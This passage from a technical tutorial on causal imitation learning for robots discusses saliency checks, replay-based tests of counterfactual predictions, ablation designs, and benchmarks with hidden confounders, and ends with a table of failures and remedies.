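1. Record the action that the policy predicts from the original images.
2. Blur a random selection of image patches and measure the squared difference between the new action and the original one.
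3. Repeat this with 100 random selections.
4. Score each patch by the average change in the action when that patch was among the blurred ones.

Even an irrelevant patch scores above zero, because other patches are blurred at the same time. Suppose only one patch matters, blurring it changes the action by 1, and each selection includes each patch with probability 1/2. The patch that matters then scores 1 and all the others score 0.5. The ranking of the patches is therefore more informative than their scores.

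The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of the highest-scoring 10% of the image that shows things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. A high ratio is a sign of failure. Calculating it requires the irrelevant regions to be marked, which a simulator can do automatically.

Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. It succeeded 59% of the time on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. Across all 41 tasks, the correlation between the ratio and the success rate was −0.77, so the ratio accounts for about 59% of the variance in success. The researchers tried five cut-offs, and 10% gave the strongest correlation.

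This is a fairly strong relationship, but some of it may have little to do with causes. It partly reflects the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Object size could also contribute. If the robot and everything relevant fill only 6% of the image, at least 40% of the top tenth must be irrelevant, even for a perfect policy, and small objects are harder to grasp. The study compares one policy across tasks, but judging a causal method requires comparing two policies on the same task.

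The ratio also misses some of the mistakes that matter most in a model of choices. It counts the robot's arm as relevant, so it can't detect a policy that picks the kettle because the arm is already moving that way. The burgers are relevant to the task too, so the ratio wouldn't have caught the fast-food robot that inferred from one remaining burger that it had already packed the other.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the policy has a single dominant way of acting in each situation. A policy that might go for either the kettle or the microwave violates this assumption, and we can learn little about how often it picks each from a change in its average movement. For high-level decisions, it would be better to record the chosen subgoal and count how often it switches when we change one variable at a time. It should switch when a new goal calls for a different subgoal, and stay the same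 when only the wallpaper changes.

### Are the counterfactuals right?

The worst-case search described earlier can show that two equally good models disagree, but not which of them is right. In a simulator, we can find out by replaying the event:

1. Save the complete state of the simulator just before an action.
2. Run the recorded action and give the model the outcome.
3. Have the model predict the outcome of a different action.
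4. Restore the saved state, run the different action with the same random disturbances, and compare the result with the prediction.

Using the same random seed may not reproduce the original disturbances. If the new action causes an extra collision and the program draws a random number for it, every later disturbance will differ. Drawing all the disturbances in advance avoids this.

In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) propose tests of this kind for a model of how objects respond to a robot. They would copy the simulator at selected moments and run alternative actions from the same state with the same seed. Their paper gives the experimental design but no results.

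*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) does report results from paired replay. Its method takes the observed outcome and adds the predicted difference in outcome between the two actions. For the expert on a line, this gives 7 + (3 − 8) = 2. The table shows, for four simulators with hidden disturbances, how much of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes each prediction explained. A negative figure means the prediction was worse than always guessing the average.

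| Prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Learned model, without the observed outcome | 38% to 46% |
| True simulator, without the observed outcome | 49% to 51% |
| Copy of the observed outcome | 7% to 44% |
| Full method, with the outcome of a different disturbance | −15% to 6% |
| Full method | 86% to 96% |

The fourth row is the most useful control because it removes only the link to the particular event and leaves the method unchanged. The collapse shows that the method was using what happened in that event.

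The method assumes that the disturbance adds to the effect of the action, and replay also revealed a case where this was false. When the disturbance instead scaled the robot's commands, as a worn motor might, the method explained at most 11% of the variation, while the learned model alone explained 41% to 42%. Recorded outcomes can suggest this problem, since they vary more for larger commands, but they can't confirm that a counterfactual is right.

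Both papers predict what follows from a robot's action. If the expert were a program, we could test a model of its choices in the same way, by changing the program's goal and rerunning it with the same random numbers. But the result would depend on how the program turns random numbers into choices. For example, the driver who overtakes with probability 0.7 in clear weather and 0.3 in rain could be a program that draws a number between 0 and 1 and overtakes in clear weather if the number is below 0.7. If it overtakes in rain when the number is below 0.3, a driver who overtook in clear weather would also have done so in rain 43% of the time. If it instead overtakes in rain when the number is above 0.7, that driver would never have done so. Both programs behave identically in the recordings, so a good score may only mean that the modeller guessed how the programmer wrote the code.

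Nobody can replay a human's choice, because that would require restoring the person's memory, attention and tiredness. Asking the expert again brings new noise. Suppose we return the expert on the line to position 2 with goal 5, and they now choose 3.4. The steady model's counterfactual answer was 2, but the difference could come from the new noise. Asking many times doesn't distinguish the steady model from the flipping model, because both predict the same average.

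Asking the experts again is still useful for checking the average choice in situations missing from the recordings. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning* (2022) notes that querying the expert in the situations a learner encounters stops the learner from treating its own actions as evidence, though this may not be possible in practice.

We can learn a little about the noise by asking experts twice in quick succession, if some of it carries over from one choice to the next. Suppose half of it does, and we select the occasions when experts aimed one unit lower than usual at goal 10. Their next choice at goal 5 should average 2.5 under the steady model and 3.5 under the flipping one. We should also repeat goal 10 with some of the experts, whose second choice should average 7.5 under both models. If it averages 8, nothing carried over and the test is uninformative. If it averages more than 8, the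 experts may be compensating for having aimed low, which could make a steady expert look like a flipping one.

### Does the gain come from the causal part?

Correct counterfactuals might still not improve the learner's performance. To test this, we can train several versions of the learner with the same networks and training time, adding one ingredient at a time. Versions 2 to 5 should receive the same number of extra examples.

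| Version | Extra examples | What an improvement over the previous version suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | |
| 2 | Recorded steps with small random changes | More varied data helps |
| 3 | Plain goal relabelling, without a model of the expert | Changing the goal helps |
| 4 | Choices from the fitted model, with noise drawn afresh | The model of the expert's choices helps |
| 5 | Choices from the fitted model, with the noise inferred from the same record | Inferring the noise helps |

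If version 3 does as well as version 5, the causal model isn't responsible for the gain. Jabri and colleagues' experiments lack these controls. For version 4, shuffling the inferred noise values between records is better than drawing new ones from a standard bell curve, because shuffling preserves their distribution.

The comparison between versions 4 and 5 needs care, because a correct model will often produce the same mix of examples with inferred noise as with fresh noise, as in Lu and colleagues' simulator. If inferring the noise helps anyway, u may contain information about the old state or goal, which would be a fault in the model. Inferring the noise can legitimately help when other parts of the example also depend on it, such as when one cautious operator makes several choices in a row.

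Yang and colleagues plan a related control in which a planner compares two plans using either shared or independent random draws. Both methods give the same average difference, but shared draws estimate it more precisely. If the two results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, shared draws reach the same precision with a tenth as many simulations. Independent draws can also make switching between plans look harmful up to half the time, even when both plans always lead to the same result under the same draws.

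*It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) measures how far a policy's action drifts when the scene changes but the task doesn't, and uses this to select examples for repairing the policy. Selecting examples this way improved robustness with far fewer examples than random selection did. The result supports the selection rule, but the rule doesn't require a causal model of the expert.

Small gains also take many trials to detect. We would need about 900 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 85%. Starting both versions from the same states with the same disturbances could halve that number if success on the matched trials had a correlation of 0.5. Neither figure accounts for differences between training runs, so each version also needs to be trained several times.

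### Does the gain survive a change in the hidden causes?

In the confounded mazes, the misleading compass did little harm until the wind changed, so a test under the original conditions would have missed the problem. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, in *CILBench*, explain how to build a more demanding test from an ordinary simulated task:

1. Add a hidden cause that affects the outcome. In their ant maze, this is a wind that pushes the robot and changes every five steps.
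2. Hide something that the expert can see, such as the direction the robot is facing.
3. Give the learner a sensor that mixes the hidden information with the hidden cause. Their compass combines the robot's direction with the wind's.
4. Train an expert in the altered environment and record its demonstrations.
5. Train learners that differ only in which inputs they receive.
6. Change the distribution of the hidden cause, leave everything else alone, and test the learners again.

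The hidden cause must be strong enough to harm ordinary imitation, but the learner's remaining inputs must still let it recover the expert's behaviour. Otherwise all methods will succeed or all will fail. The expert should also repeat the task under the new conditions, since stronger wind may make the task harder for the expert too. Testing several strengths of the change, including no change, shows how much performance the causal method loses when the misleading sensor would have been useful.

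GAIL's discriminator had a lower loss when its input included the compass. Tagor and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to misleading features, and suggest that a low loss during training could be a warning sign. But extra information would usually lower a discriminator's loss anyway, so a low loss is weak evidence of a hidden cause.

Yang and colleagues plan to violate their assumption of complete records by letting the policy that generates the data use information missing from them. This is a good check on the test, because if a method that relies on complete records still appears to work, the missing information was probably too weak to matter.

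Some hidden causes are harder to vary. AIhub's *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (2022) describes persistent wind and a person's hand gesture that a self-driving car misses. We can add wind to a simulator, but a realistic gesture requires a model of how people signal and how drivers respond. With recordings of human experts, we can train on data from one hospital or group of drivers and test on data from another, where the hidden conditions probably differ. A drop in accuracy is a warning, although the experts in the second group may just decide differently.

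### Failures, signs and remedies

The table follows the order of the whole procedure. Most of the signs have more than one possible cause, so they indicate where to look first.

| Stage | Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the decision | The marked start comes after the expert has decided | The hand's direction predicts the choice almost perfectly | Mark the start earlier and leave out movement already under way |
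| Defining the decision | Labels record outcomes instead of plans | Accidents appear as deliberate choices | Use the instructions or ask the operator |
| Defining the decision | The dataset contains only successes | Inferred noise varies with the goal | Keep the failed attempts |
| Finding causes | The policy relies on something that merely accompanies the choice | It predicts held-out demonstrations well but acts badly | Vary the scene, or ask the expert about states where candidate policies disagree |
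| Finding causes | The policy ignores the goal | Its choice stays the same when the instruction changes | Demonstrate several goals in the same scene |
| Hidden causes | An input carries the influence of a hidden cause | Performance collapses when conditions change | Find an adjustment set or record the hidden cause |
| Hidden causes | Nobody knows the causal graph | Plausible graphs recommend different inputs | Test each set of inputs, or use partial identification, as Ruan and colleagues do |
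| Hidden causes | A disturbance outlasts the chosen instrument | An older state gives a different estimate | Use the older state and collect more data |
| Hidden causes | The learner treats its own actions as evidence | It grows more confident after each failure | Infer the context only from how the environment responds |
| Fitting the mechanism | The data don't determine the counterfactuals | Equally good models disagree | Collect repeated choices, or report the range of answers |
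| Fitting the mechanism | The inferred noise contains the old goal | Another network can predict the goal from u | Refit the model with u independent of the goal |
| Generating examples | The generated choices are wrong | Success falls as their share of the data grows | Stay closer to the demonstrated goals |
| Training | The discriminator is overconfident | Nearly all the learner's rewards are at one extreme | Penalise extreme outputs |
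| Training | The learner chooses well but moves badly | It reaches for the right object and drops it | Improve the low-level controller |
| Checking | The gain comes from extra data or changed goals | Simpler augmentation works equally well | Use the simpler method |
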